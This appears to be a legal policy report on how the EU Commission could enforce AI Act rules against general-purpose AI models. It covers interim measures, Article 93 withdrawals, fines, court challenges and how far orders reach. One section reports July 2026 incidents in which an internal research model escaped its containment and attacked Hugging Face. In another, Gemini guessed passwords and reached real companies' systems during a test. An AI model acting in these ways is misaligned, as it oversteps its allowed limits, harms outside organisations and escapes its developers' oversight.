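The Commission planned a single implementing act for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, according to MLex's *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission*. The Commission published the draft on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April, as PPC Land (2026) reported. It hoped to adopt the act by the end of June but did so only on 20 July. The act entered into force on 10 August, so for the first eight days that the Commission had enforcement powers, it could use Article 93 but could not order interim measures.

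The power to order interim measures hardly changed, if at all. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarises the draft in almost the same words as the final version, including the odd reference to safety requirements. The Commission did change several other provisions:

| Subject | March draft | Final regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interim measures | Before proceedings open, if urgent, on a prima facie infringement | Same |
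| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | These words removed, but the list of reasons remains open |
| Logs of the Commission's testing | Provider may have to disable and remove logging | Provider may have to disable logging |
| Objections to outside experts | No formal right for the provider | Provider may submit reasoned observations |

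Some of these changes partly met industry's requests. CCIA Europe, for example, had asked for at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings and for a right to object to experts. It had also asked the Commission to delete Article 5(3), or at least to add a hearing right and a stricter test of urgency. The Commission granted none of the requests about Article 5(3), which suggests that it kept the power deliberately.

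Few others seem to have discussed interim measures in detail. The law firm CMS gave them one sentence in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that the rules on access to models went beyond the Act, but did not mention interim measures. It also asked for oral hearings and an independent official to settle procedural disputes, but the final regulation provides for neither.

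### The argument that the Commission exceeded its mandate

Competition legislation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act themselves contain the power to order interim measures, so the Commission's implementing rules for those laws can deal with the details. The draft rules for the Digital Services Act, for example, covered inspections, outside auditors, the right to be heard and access to the file, according to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*.

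The AI Act doesn't mention interim measures against models. The Commission created the power in an implementing act, which can add detail to a law but can't amend or supplement it. The Commission cited as its mandate Article 92(6), which lets it set the "detailed arrangements and the conditions" for evaluations (European Commission), and Article 101(6), which covers arrangements and "procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine.

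An interim ban on a model is not part of an evaluation, and it is hard to see as a safeguard for the provider. The Commission must order it before fine proceedings open, so it is arguably not part of those proceedings either. The regulation's description of its subject matter covers only evaluations and fine proceedings, and none of its recitals explains why interim measures are needed.

CCIA Europe argues that the AI Act and the market surveillance regulation allow interim measures only against AI systems, and that the Commission can't extend them to models by itself. It adds that interim measures could affect many products built on a model and might be unworkable for open-source models.

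Case law gives the argument some support. In 2012, the Court of Justice annulled implementing rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders, partly because they gave border guards powers over people that only the legislature could grant. Banning a company's product intrudes in a different way, but it is also more than a procedural detail.

In the Digital Omnibus, legislators wrote detailed powers for the AI Office to enforce rules on AI systems into the Act itself, in a new Article 75a (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). Under an earlier working paper of the Council of the European Union, an implementing act would have specified these enforcement measures. Legislators adopted the new article on 8 July 2026, 12 days before the Commission adopted Article 5(3), but did not add interim measures against models. They may have thought the Commission already had enough power, since its draft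 had been public for almost four months.

### The argument that it did not

The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 already gave it this power, by expressly allowing it to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. CCIA Europe is therefore wrong to suggest that only AI systems can face such measures. On this view, Article 5(3) only sets out how to use the power in an emergency, and it protects providers by requiring urgency and a prima facie infringement, neither of which Article 93 mentions.

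The Commission could also rely on *Camera Care* (1980). A British camera shop wanted the Commission to make the manufacturer Hasselblad resume supplies during the investigation of a competition complaint. The competition rules then had no provision on interim measures, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them, because otherwise its final decision might come too late to have any effect. The measures had to be urgent and temporary, and the companies kept their procedural rights. The EU wrote the power into its competition legislation only in 2002.

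A committee of member state representatives approved the regulation. This gives it political support, but the committee couldn't give the Commission a power that isn't in the Act.

This defence has two problems. First, if Article 5(3) only organises the use of Article 93, it is largely unnecessary, because Article 5(2) already confirms that the Commission can use Article 93 before opening proceedings. Article 93 also doesn't authorise the Commission to adopt implementing rules. Second, in *Ford* (1984), a later competition case, the court annulled an interim order because it went beyond what the Commission could require in its final decision. The final decision in proceedings to impose a fine is a fine, so a ban would have to be tied to Article 93 to satisfy *Ford*.

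Article 5(3) therefore looks vulnerable to legal challenge as a separate power. An order to stop supplying a model would be much more likely to be upheld if the Commission could show that Article 93 also allowed it.

### Using both powers in one decision

The Commission could adopt one decision that requests a restriction under Article 93 and orders the same thing as an interim measure. Each power would cover some of the other's weaknesses:

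| | Request under Article 93 | Interim measure under Article 5(3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | "Request" | "Order" |
| Legal basis | The AI Act | An implementing act |
| Infringement | Not mentioned | Prima facie finding required |
| Urgency | Needed only to skip the prior hearing | Always needed |
| After fine proceedings open | Available | Apparently unavailable |
| Fine for disobedience | Express | Not express |

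If a court later struck down Article 5(3), the request under Article 93 could still stand, provided the decision justified it separately. The provider would also risk a fine for ignoring the request, and that risk removes the main weakness of an interim order. The extra drafting would take perhaps a few hours.

The combination works less well if the Commission wants a safety filter instead of a ban. Without an evaluation, Article 5(3) would be the only legal basis for ordering the filter. In an emergency, the Commission would do better to restrict the model first and let the provider propose the filter to get the restriction lifted.

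## Fines and court challenges

A provider that refuses to withdraw a dangerous model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. But the Commission would probably need at least five weeks to impose one, and it can't charge model providers a daily penalty in the meantime. The provider can also challenge the withdrawal in the EU's General Court. The measure stays in force during the case unless the court's president suspends it, which could happen within days.

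### What the Commission can fine

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes "the relevant provisions" of the Act, fails to answer an information request properly, does not carry out a measure requested under Article 93, or refuses access for an evaluation.

If a provider ignored a withdrawal request, the Commission would only have to show that the request was lawful and that the provider had not complied. A provider that kept selling a model after receiving a formal decision would find it hard to argue that it did so by accident.

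The Future of Life Institute thinks the broad phrase "relevant provisions" probably covers procedural duties too, including the general duty in Article 53 to cooperate with the Commission. A provider that ignored an interim measure would arguably breach that duty, so the Commission might be able to fine it even though Article 101 doesn't mention interim measures. But the duty is vague, and a court might hesitate to uphold a large fine based on it alone.

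The ceiling is the same in all four cases. Christoph mistakenly gives a lower one, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model. The text on the European Commission's site, which includes the amendments of July 2026, has no lower ceiling for these failures. Christoph may have been thinking of Article 99, which sets those amounts for giving false information to national authorities. A lower ceiling would make it cheaper for a provider to delay an investigation in an emergency by staying silent.

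### How large a fine could be

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025. A fine on Google in 2026 could reach about $12 billion if the whole group's revenue counted. Article 101 mentions only the provider's turnover, without specifying whether that includes its parent company's. The Commission includes the parent's turnover in competition cases and would presumably do the same here. A fine imposed in 2027 would depend on revenue in 2026.

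For a company with turnover below €500 million, the ceiling is €15 million. A small developer with €50 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to 30% of its turnover. The Act's general rules on fines have lower ceilings for smaller companies, but Article 101 does not.

The fine would probably be well below the maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate. Continuing to sell a model that could help someone carry out a mass attack would be extremely serious, but the infringement might have lasted only a few weeks if the Commission acted quickly.

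The Commission must also take account of the provider's commitments, including those made under the Code of Practice. Presumably this would help a provider that had kept its commitments and count against one that had broken them, but Article 101 doesn't specify this.

### Fine proceedings

The Commission first opens formal proceedings, then sends the provider its preliminary findings. The Commission's procedural regulation sets no deadline for either step. If the only issue were that the provider had ignored a withdrawal request, the Commission could probably do both on the same day.

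The provider then has at least 21 calendar days to reply in writing, compared with 10 working days for the hearing before a withdrawal. The Commission may ignore late replies. If it sent its findings on Monday 1 March 2027 and allowed only the minimum, the provider would have until 22 March, and the Commission could in theory adopt the fine the next day.

The reply can be at most 50 pages, with up to 4,700 characters per page. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are reasonable in number and length. The limit should save the Commission some reading time, but a provider could still attach thousands of pages of test results.

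Access to the file is more likely to cause delays. The provider can ask to see the evidence once it has the preliminary findings. The Commission must give it every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not share it with the provider. They have one week to ask for versions the provider's own staff can read.

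Disputes over confidentiality could take longer. An outside laboratory that tested the model might want to keep its methods secret. If the Commission disagrees, it must give the laboratory a week to object. If the laboratory objects, the Commission can still order disclosure, but it must wait at least another week before releasing the document. The provider could reasonably ask to delay its reply until it had seen the evidence.

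After considering the reply, the Commission either imposes a fine or closes the case. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, the Commission must hear that company's views before closing it.

The five-year limitation period is unlikely to prevent a fine, because information requests, access requests and the opening of proceedings all restart it. Once the decision to fine becomes final, the Commission has another five years to collect the money. It could therefore deal with the danger before pursuing a fine.

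### Why a fine can't stop a model within days

If the Commission treated a refusal as a priority, it could probably impose a fine in five to eight weeks. This estimate allows one or two weeks to prepare the findings, three weeks for the reply, and one to three weeks to adopt the decision. A fine for inadequate safety testing would take much longer, because the Commission would have to prove what the provider had done wrong. Christoph points out that none of the first proceedings under the Digital Services Act led to a fine within a year, although the Commission opened its proceeding against X within months of the rules taking effect.

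Even then, a fine would not take the model off the market. It punishes the provider for past conduct. If the provider pays the fine and keeps selling the model, the Commission has to start new proceedings over the continued refusal.

A company could also decide that refusing to comply was worth the fine. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide revenue, or about 11 days of revenue. If a quarter of that revenue came from the EU, the fine would equal about 44 days of EU revenue. A company that expected to win in court after six months might therefore lose more money by complying than by paying the fine.

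Most large companies would probably still comply, partly because they would risk lawsuits if they openly defied the Commission and the model then hurt someone. A fine may be hard to collect from a company with few assets in the EU, because the Commission recovers unpaid fines through the courts of the member states, which can't seize assets held elsewhere.

A company may be able to delay paying a fine. In competition cases, it normally has three months to pay and can provide a bank guarantee instead while it appeals.

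### Daily penalty payments

Periodic penalty payments would suit an emergency much better than a one-off fine, but the Commission can't impose them on model providers. The stray references to them in Article 101 and the procedural regulation don't create the power. The Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives the Commission a slightly better argument. It says that providers' duties should be enforceable "inter alia, by means of fines", which implies that there are other means, but Article 93 already provides some.

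The rules on court review also suggest that the Commission can't impose penalty payments on providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 101 lets the EU courts cancel, reduce or increase "a fine" but doesn't mention penalty payments. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus, introduced daily penalties for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision and expressly gave the courts the same powers over those penalties. It did not amend Article 101 to do the same for models.

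Under competition law, the Commission can impose daily payments on a company that disobeys its orders, a power it lacks under the AI Act. In June 2026, it ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants use WhatsApp while it investigated the company's policy of blocking them. According to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, Meta could face daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover if it disobeyed. For a company of Alphabet's size, the maximum would be about $55 million a day. Payments at that rate would take 219 days to reach the maximum fine under the AI Act, but they would put pressure on the company from the first day.

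The Commission's best substitute for a daily penalty is to warn the provider, in the withdrawal decision, that each further day the model stays on the market will increase the fine. This is legally sound, because the Commission must consider duration when it sets the fine. The warning would deter less than a daily penalty, since the provider would not know how much each day would add.

### Challenging a measure in court

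The EU courts can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act. A provider has two months and 10 days from notification to bring a case before the General Court, which hears companies' challenges to EU decisions. The provider can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

The judges can change the amount of a fine, but they can only uphold a withdrawal or annul it, in whole or in part. They could not, for example, replace it with a requirement to add a safety filter.

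Under Article 93, the Commission would "request" a withdrawal, but the court accepts challenges only to measures with binding legal effects. A provider that wanted the withdrawal annulled would therefore have to argue that the request was binding, which the Commission would also want the court to find. If the provider instead thought it could ignore the request, it would have nothing to challenge until the Commission fined it.

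Some companies use most of the time they have to challenge an order. Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026) reported on 16 July that the Commission had ordered Google to share search data with competitors. Google went to court on 29 September, 75 days later, and asked for the order to be suspended, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Meta challenged the WhatsApp order in August, about two months after the Commission adopted it, according to Meta's lawyers at Slaughter and May. But a provider whose main model had just been taken off the EU market would probably go to court within days.

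A final judgment would come too late to matter much. In 2024, Technius challenged its designation as a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act. The General Court ruled on 14 October 2026 (InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026)). The case number suggests that Technius sued early in 2024, so the case probably took more than two and a half years. By then, the judges had to consider whether the company still had an interest in the outcome. The court can be much faster under an expedited procedure. It ruled on ByteDance's challenge to its designation under the Digital Markets Act in eight months, but an AI company may have replaced its model even in that time.

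### When the court's president can suspend a measure

Because final judgments take so long, the more important ruling would be on whether to suspend the withdrawal during the case. Suing doesn't suspend an EU decision automatically. The provider has to apply separately to the president of the General Court, who considers three things:

- **Prima facie case:** at least one of the provider's legal arguments must look serious at first sight.
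- **Urgency:** the provider must be likely to suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment.
- **Balance of interests:** the provider's interest in suspension must outweigh the public interest in applying the measure immediately.

The provider must satisfy all three tests, and urgency is often the hardest. For example, Poland failed to stop an EU trade agreement from applying because it had not sufficiently shown that the agreement would cause the harm that urgency requires, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland's application* (2026) announced on 29 September. The ruling came 142 days after Poland applied.

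In a very urgent case, the president can suspend a measure before hearing the Commission, and can change or cancel the suspension later. A provider that runs its model on its own servers could put it back on sale within minutes of a suspension.

The following cases show how long technology and data companies have waited for a ruling on suspension:

| Company | What it challenged | Time from lawsuit to ruling | Result |
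| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMS Health (2001) | Interim order to license a data structure to competitors | 4 days for a temporary suspension, 81 days for the full ruling | Suspended |
| Amazon (2023) | Duties under the Digital Services Act, including publishing a database of its adverts | 84 days | Suspended for the advert database only |
| ByteDance (2023–24) | Designation under the Digital Markets Act | 85 days | Not suspended |

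The IMS Health case is old, but it is the closest comparison to an emergency order against a model because it also involved interim measures by the Commission. The president suspended the Commission's order before hearing from the Commission, then extended the suspension until the final judgment. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* suggests that this defeat helped deter the Commission from using interim measures again for almost two decades.

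The Commission appealed against the suspension Amazon had won, and the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed it in March 2024, 182 days after the first ruling. He accepted that Amazon might suffer serious and irreparable harm, but decided that the public interest in applying the law outweighed it. He reasoned that a delay of several years could leave people exposed to the risks that the legislators had wanted to reduce.

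### Whether a court would put a dangerous model back on sale

A provider would probably have a prima facie case. It could argue that the Commission should have evaluated the model first, or that the procedural regulation could not create a power to order interim measures. Both arguments are serious enough to deserve a full hearing, even if the court eventually rejected them.

Urgency would depend on the company. The courts don't normally treat lost revenue as irreparable, because a company can claim damages if it wins. They make exceptions if the measure threatens the company's survival or would permanently change its market position. A European start-up that earned most of its money from a single model might not survive a year without selling it in the EU, while Google could. A larger provider could argue that its customers would switch to a competitor and never return, but it would have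 to show why it couldn't win them back.

The balance of interests would usually favour the Commission if lives were at risk. In 1996, the Court of Justice refused to suspend a worldwide ban on British beef exports during the mad cow disease crisis. The court gave priority to public health, even though the ban was causing enormous losses and scientists were still unsure how the disease affected people. A court president would probably take the same approach to a model that gave working instructions for a biological weapon.

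The Commission's case would be weaker if its evidence were thin or the measure went further than necessary. Suppose the danger came only from the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a hospital was using the same model to summarise patient records. The president might leave the ban in place for new customers but let the hospital keep using the model. The Commission could make such a ruling less likely by including exceptions of this kind in the measure itself.

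The Commission's lawyers should prepare their defence while the AI Office is still drafting the withdrawal order, to guard against the court suspending it in the first few days. If they could send the court the main test results within hours of an application for suspension, the court's president would have less reason to rule without hearing the Commission. This work need not delay the order, because the defence would rely on the same evidence.

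## What an order could reach

An order under Article 93 would work best against a model that runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider could cut off customers in the EU within hours. It would do little about a model people have already downloaded, and it might not apply to one the provider has never released. If the danger came from a provider's own chatbot, the Commission could act against the chatbot instead, using powers that legislators strengthened in July 2026. Those powers include daily penalties, but they probably wouldn't lead to an order any sooner.

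### The EU market and the rest of the world

Article 93 covers only a model's supply in the EU. A provider that withdrew a model there could keep selling it in the United States, Britain or Japan, and wouldn't have to delete it. It could presumably even keep running the model in a data centre in Ireland for customers outside the EU, because the Act applies based on the market the provider supplies, not the location of its computers.

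Whether an order limited to the EU is enough depends on the danger. If a chatbot were encouraging vulnerable users to harm themselves, cutting off users in the EU would protect them. But if a model could break into hospital computers, a criminal outside the EU could still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon. The Commission would then need other governments to act too, or the provider to withdraw the model everywhere, which the Commission can suggest but can't require.

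Some providers might do this anyway, since selling a model elsewhere after the EU had declared it dangerous would expose them to lawsuits. One country's measure can also spread by accident, as happened with the US export controls on Anthropic's models, which Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) mentions. An EU order is less likely to spread this way because location is much easier to check than nationality.

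### Models on the provider's servers

The Act doesn't explain how a provider should carry out a withdrawal. If customers reach the model through an app, a website or an API, the provider would probably have to:

- remove the model from the menu for accounts registered in the EU
- reject API requests from customers with an EU billing address
- block internet addresses in the EU
- get the cloud companies that resell the model to switch it off for their EU customers

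These are mostly changes to settings. The provider should be able to make them on its own service in a few hours, and resellers perhaps in a day or two. OpenAI used this technique in 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the data protection authority there intervened.

Some people would bypass the block with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The provider could identify many of them by checking payment cards and phone numbers. Since a withdrawal only has to aim at ending supply, the provider would probably be in compliance even if a few users kept access.

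Settling which versions the provider has to withdraw may be harder. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers could claim to have fixed the problem, or to have shut down one model and started using another. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the first and usually most expensive stage of training) as one model, so a request could cover every version from that run, including future ones. If the provider switched to a model from a different run, the Commission would need new evidence.

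### Models inside other companies' products

Most companies that build on a model use the provider's API, so their products would lose access to the model at the same time as its other users. Some products can switch automatically to a competitor's model, but others would stop working. That could be dangerous if, for example, an emergency call centre used the model to translate calls. The Commission could exempt such customers for a few days while they found a replacement.

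Some customers have their own copy of the model. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include copying it onto a customer's infrastructure. If a bank runs a copy in its own data centre, the provider may have no way to switch it off. A recall would then depend on the contract and on the bank's cooperation, because Article 93 lets the Commission make requests only to the provider. A national authority could act against the bank's AI system, but it would have to open its own case.

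An order to the provider could also miss products sold from outside the EU. Suppose a software company in Boston uses the model through an American account and sells its product in Germany. People in Germany could still use the model through that product after the provider had cut off its EU customers. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the original provider has clearly excluded use in the EU, the Boston company becomes the model's provider when it sells the product there. The Commission could then send that company a separate request. But the Commission would first need to know that the company existed, so it should ask the original provider early on which customers sell to the EU.

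### Models that anyone can download

The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market also include uploading it to a public catalogue or repository, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. In theory, withdrawing such a model is easy. The provider deletes the files from Hugging Face or a similar site, or blocks downloads from the EU, and stops offering the model through its own API.

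Copies of the weights that people had already downloaded would remain after an order. The provider can't disable them remotely, and anyone who has them can upload them again under a different name. In early 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later. Many open-source licences are also irrevocable, so the provider couldn't cancel the rights of people who had kept to the terms.

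Modified versions add to the problem. Developers often retrain popular open models within days of their release, sometimes removing the safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer becomes the provider of a new model if the retraining uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Most modifications use far less, so the Commission could send a request only to the original provider, who doesn't control the modified copy.

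A recall of a downloadable model would therefore be mostly symbolic after the first few days. Even an emergency decision would take two to five days from the first draft, and thousands of people could have the weights by then. A withdrawal would still have some effect, because many people use the largest models through hosted services instead of buying the expensive hardware to run them, and European companies would hesitate to build products on a model that the Commission had declared dangerous. But it would not stop a determined attacker. For downloadable models, the provider's tests before release matter much more than anything the Commission can do afterwards.

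### Models used only inside the company

AI companies often use their newest models internally before they sell them. OpenAI used GPT-4 for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). Some models are never released outside the company.

Internal use can count as placing a model on the market. The Commission's examples, as listed by Bird & Bird, include a model that a company uses in internal processes, if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others or affect people's rights in the EU. The Act would probably apply if a company used an unreleased model to decide which customers' accounts to close, but not if staff used it only to summarise their meetings.

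A model that helps engineers build the next model is a harder case. Pistillo argues that the Act could cover it, because a company that connects a model to tools and lets its staff use it has created an AI system. A recital of the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has put a system containing it into service. The European Commission's help desk for the Act supports part of this argument, as it considers that AI agents will typically be AI systems. The system must also have a link to the EU, such as staff in a Dublin office who use it.

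Pistillo concedes that "placing on the market" doesn't naturally suggest a company using its own model, and he treats the question as open. Even if the phrase does cover internal use, an Article 93 order would restrict little of it. The Commission could make the company stop using the model in its Dublin office and in the services it sells to Europeans, but engineers in San Francisco could carry on using it. Nobody outside the company would notice if it ignored the order.

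A mitigation measure would be more useful than a withdrawal. Pandit suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until the provider had solved the model's safety problems. That would deal directly with a model that attacks other organisations' computers. But the Commission would have to evaluate the model before requiring mitigation, and to evaluate an internal model it would first have to establish that the Act applies.

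### The dispute over models in testing

The incidents of July 2026 made it a practical question whether the Act covers models used only inside a company. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) writes that OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". If the Act doesn't cover such models, the Commission can't restrict them, and the investigation that Euronews reported in October has a weaker legal basis.

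The argument against the Commission rests on Article 2(8), which, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the law "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports his view, because it leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

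Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less certain. He told Soares that there was no clear consensus, and that the difficulty arises because the Act is a product law. Such laws are written for products whose manufacturer decides when they leave the factory.

The Commission accepts part of the lawyers' argument. Bot Mutiny reports that an unnamed official said the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase". But the official considers the Act enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

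The comparison explains why somebody should be able to intervene, but it doesn't show that the AI Act gives the Commission that power. Under Article 2, whether the Act applies depends on whether the provider supplied the model, not on whether the model had effects in the EU. If a prototype car rolled out of a factory and hit a cyclist, the manufacturer would have to answer for the injury, but it wouldn't have put the car on sale. The official may have had in mind the Act's definition of systemic risk, which does refer to an impact on the EU market. But that definition only helps to determine which models' providers have extra duties once the Act applies, not whether it applies.

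The Commission has better arguments than the virus.

One is that the exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape hardly fits this definition, because the company didn't mean to test anything on Hugging Face's computers. But some of the incidents seem to fit it better. Soares reports that Google's Gemini model reached three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing passwords for systems that it treated as part of the test. A company that runs a hacking test on the open internet can't easily claim that the test took place under laboratory conditions.

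Another argument is that some duties begin before release. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code of Practice says the same, and its signatories promise to go ahead with developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. The Act itself contains at least one such duty, since the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk can fall while the model is still in training. That deadline would make little sense if the Act covered nothing that happens before release.

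A company may have duties concerning a model's development because it later sells the model, but Pistillo warns that this doesn't mean the Act covers models the company never sells. On this view, the Commission could punish careless testing after the model came onto the market, but could not intervene while the test was going wrong.

The guidelines define a model broadly, which may solve this problem in some cases. If an unreleased version comes from the same pre-training run as a released one, the Commission considers both the same model, which is already on the market. The exclusion for testing "prior to" release would then arguably no longer apply. This argument wouldn't cover a model from a new run, and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

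Companies could also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models that they develop and use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. It looks too narrow to protect most commercial laboratories. Pistillo compares it to a similar exemption in EU chemicals law, which covers small-scale work under controlled conditions, and contrasts such work with research aimed at developing products. A small model that researchers train to study deception might qualify, but one that a company uses to improve its next product probably wouldn't. Pistillo admits that the line is blurry and that some purely scientific projects are enormous.

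The Commission's position on information requests seems good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with systemic risk in the EU, and how they contain their experiments is relevant to how well they manage risk in general. Both have answered the questions, so no court has had to decide. The lawyers are probably right about withdrawing a model that has never been on the market in any version. In an emergency, the Commission would do better to act against a related model that is on sale, if the evidence shows that the related model has the same fault.

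### Models sold before August 2025

The European Commission confirms on its guidelines page that providers who placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. Even then, they don't have to retrain a model or make it unlearn data if this isn't feasible. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), they must disclose what information is missing and justify the gap.

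The transitional provision postpones providers' duties but doesn't mention the Commission's powers, and the withdrawal clause in Article 93 doesn't require an infringement. The Commission could therefore argue that it can already request the withdrawal of an older model that turns out to be dangerous. The provider could reply that complying with such a request is one of the duties it has until 2027 to prepare for. The Commission's reading seems better, because otherwise, for two years, nobody could use the Act to remove a dangerous older model.

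Interim measures require a prima facie infringement, and a provider can hardly have infringed duties that don't apply to it yet. For older models, the Commission would therefore have to rely on Article 93 alone.

Few customers still depend on the hosted models of early 2025, so the transition matters most for downloadable models, which people can keep using indefinitely. It may also cover some newer versions. If a provider released an update in 2026 from the same pre-training run as a model it was already selling in July 2025, the Commission's guidelines would treat the two as the same model, and the provider could claim the later deadline for both. This broad definition of a model helps the Commission in the dispute over testing, but here it would give the provider more time to comply.

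### Acting against the service instead

If the danger came from a chatbot or agent built by the model's own provider, the Commission could act against the service rather than the model. The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office solely responsible for most of these systems. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* dates the amendments to 27 July 2026, and the powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

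The AI Office is normally responsible only for supervising providers. It could act against OpenAI over ChatGPT, but if a recruitment agency used ChatGPT unlawfully, a national authority would have to deal with the agency. A national authority that suspects OpenAI of breaking the rules can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Four months is far too long in an emergency, although the Office could reply the same day.

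The powers themselves go further than those over models. The Office can:

- carry out remote or on-site inspections
- order a company to give access to its system and explain it
- order a company to keep documents and data
- make a company's commitments binding
- impose fines and daily penalty payments

Inspections are new, and they could matter if a company were hiding test results. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the Office can apply for it in advance. The judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether the investigation is necessary. These powers would help inspectors in Dublin, where several American companies have their European headquarters, but wouldn't get them into an office in San Francisco.

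Commitments are also stronger than under Article 93. Any provider that the Office is investigating over one of these systems can offer them, even if the underlying model has no systemic risk. If the provider breaks them, the Office can fine it and impose daily payments. The rules on models don't make clear whether a provider can offer commitments when its model has no systemic risk, or whether the Office can penalise it for breaking them.

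The Office can use daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to enforce an order to withdraw or recall a system. The one-off fines are mostly the same as for models, but rise to 7% of annual turnover or €35 million for practices that the Act prohibits.

### The ways to remove a service

The Commission would ordinarily act by deciding that the provider has broken the rules. The Office must first send the provider its preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. It can then order the provider to comply within a "reasonable period". The Act sets no deadline for any of these steps, but it gives the provider at least 10 working days to comment.

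Article 79 offers a procedure for systems that put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It has more deadlines:

| Stage | Time limit |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluating the system | None |
| Hearing the company | At least 10 working days, unless urgent |
| Fixing, withdrawing or recalling the system | Set by the authority, at most 15 working days |
| Banning the system provisionally if the company fails to act | None |
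| Objections to the ban from other authorities | 3 months, or 30 days for prohibited practices |

In an ordinary case, the hearing and the time to comply could take up to 25 working days, or five weeks, after the evaluation. In an emergency, an authority could shorten this greatly by hearing the company afterwards and giving it a day to comply. The period for objections does not delay the ban, which applies in the meantime.

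The procedure fits the AI Office awkwardly because legislators wrote it for national authorities, which must notify the Commission of their measures. If the AI Office followed it exactly, it would have to notify the Commission, which it is part of.

A third possibility is Article 19 of the 2019 market surveillance regulation, which requires authorities to ensure the withdrawal or recall of a product that presents a serious risk if nothing else would remove the danger. A risk is serious if its likelihood and severity call for rapid intervention. The product need not have broken any rule, and there is no waiting period beyond the usual hearing, so the article seems well suited to an emergency.

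It is unclear whether the AI Office can use Article 19. The original Act gave the Office all the powers in the 2019 regulation. The amended Act's list of the Office's powers refers to only two of that regulation's provisions, and neither is Article 19. One of the two does mention immediate withdrawal and recall, but as a response to products that break the rules or endanger their users. The danger to users would not include the danger to a person poisoned in someone else's chatbot-assisted attack, because that person is not a user. The Office could argue that legislators didn't mean to remove a power over serious risks while they were strengthening its others. A court might well agree, but the provider would have grounds to dispute it.

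### Whether this would be faster

Acting against the service probably wouldn't produce an order any sooner. The provider has the same right to be heard, with the same exception for urgent cases. The commissioners would presumably have to adopt the decision in the same way, and the Office could give national authorities the required notice by email.

| | The model (Article 93) | The provider's own service (Article 75 and following) |
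| --- | --- | --- |
| Infringement | Not mentioned | Usually required |
| Hearing | 10 working days, unless urgent | Same |
| Time from draft to decision in an emergency | 2 to 5 days | Probably the same |
| Daily penalties | None | Up to 5% of daily turnover |
| Other companies' products | Lose the model | Keep running |

The procedure for systems could even be slower, because few rules apply to an ordinary chatbot. In August 2026, the European Commission began enforcing the transparency duties and the bans on practices such as harmful manipulation. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, and most chatbots won't count as high-risk when they do. If a chatbot broke one of the bans, for example by manipulating vulnerable people, the AI Office could act against it quickly. But a chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent might break none of the rules for systems. The Office could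 cite the provider's duties concerning the underlying model, but it would then be using the procedure for systems to bring a case about the model.

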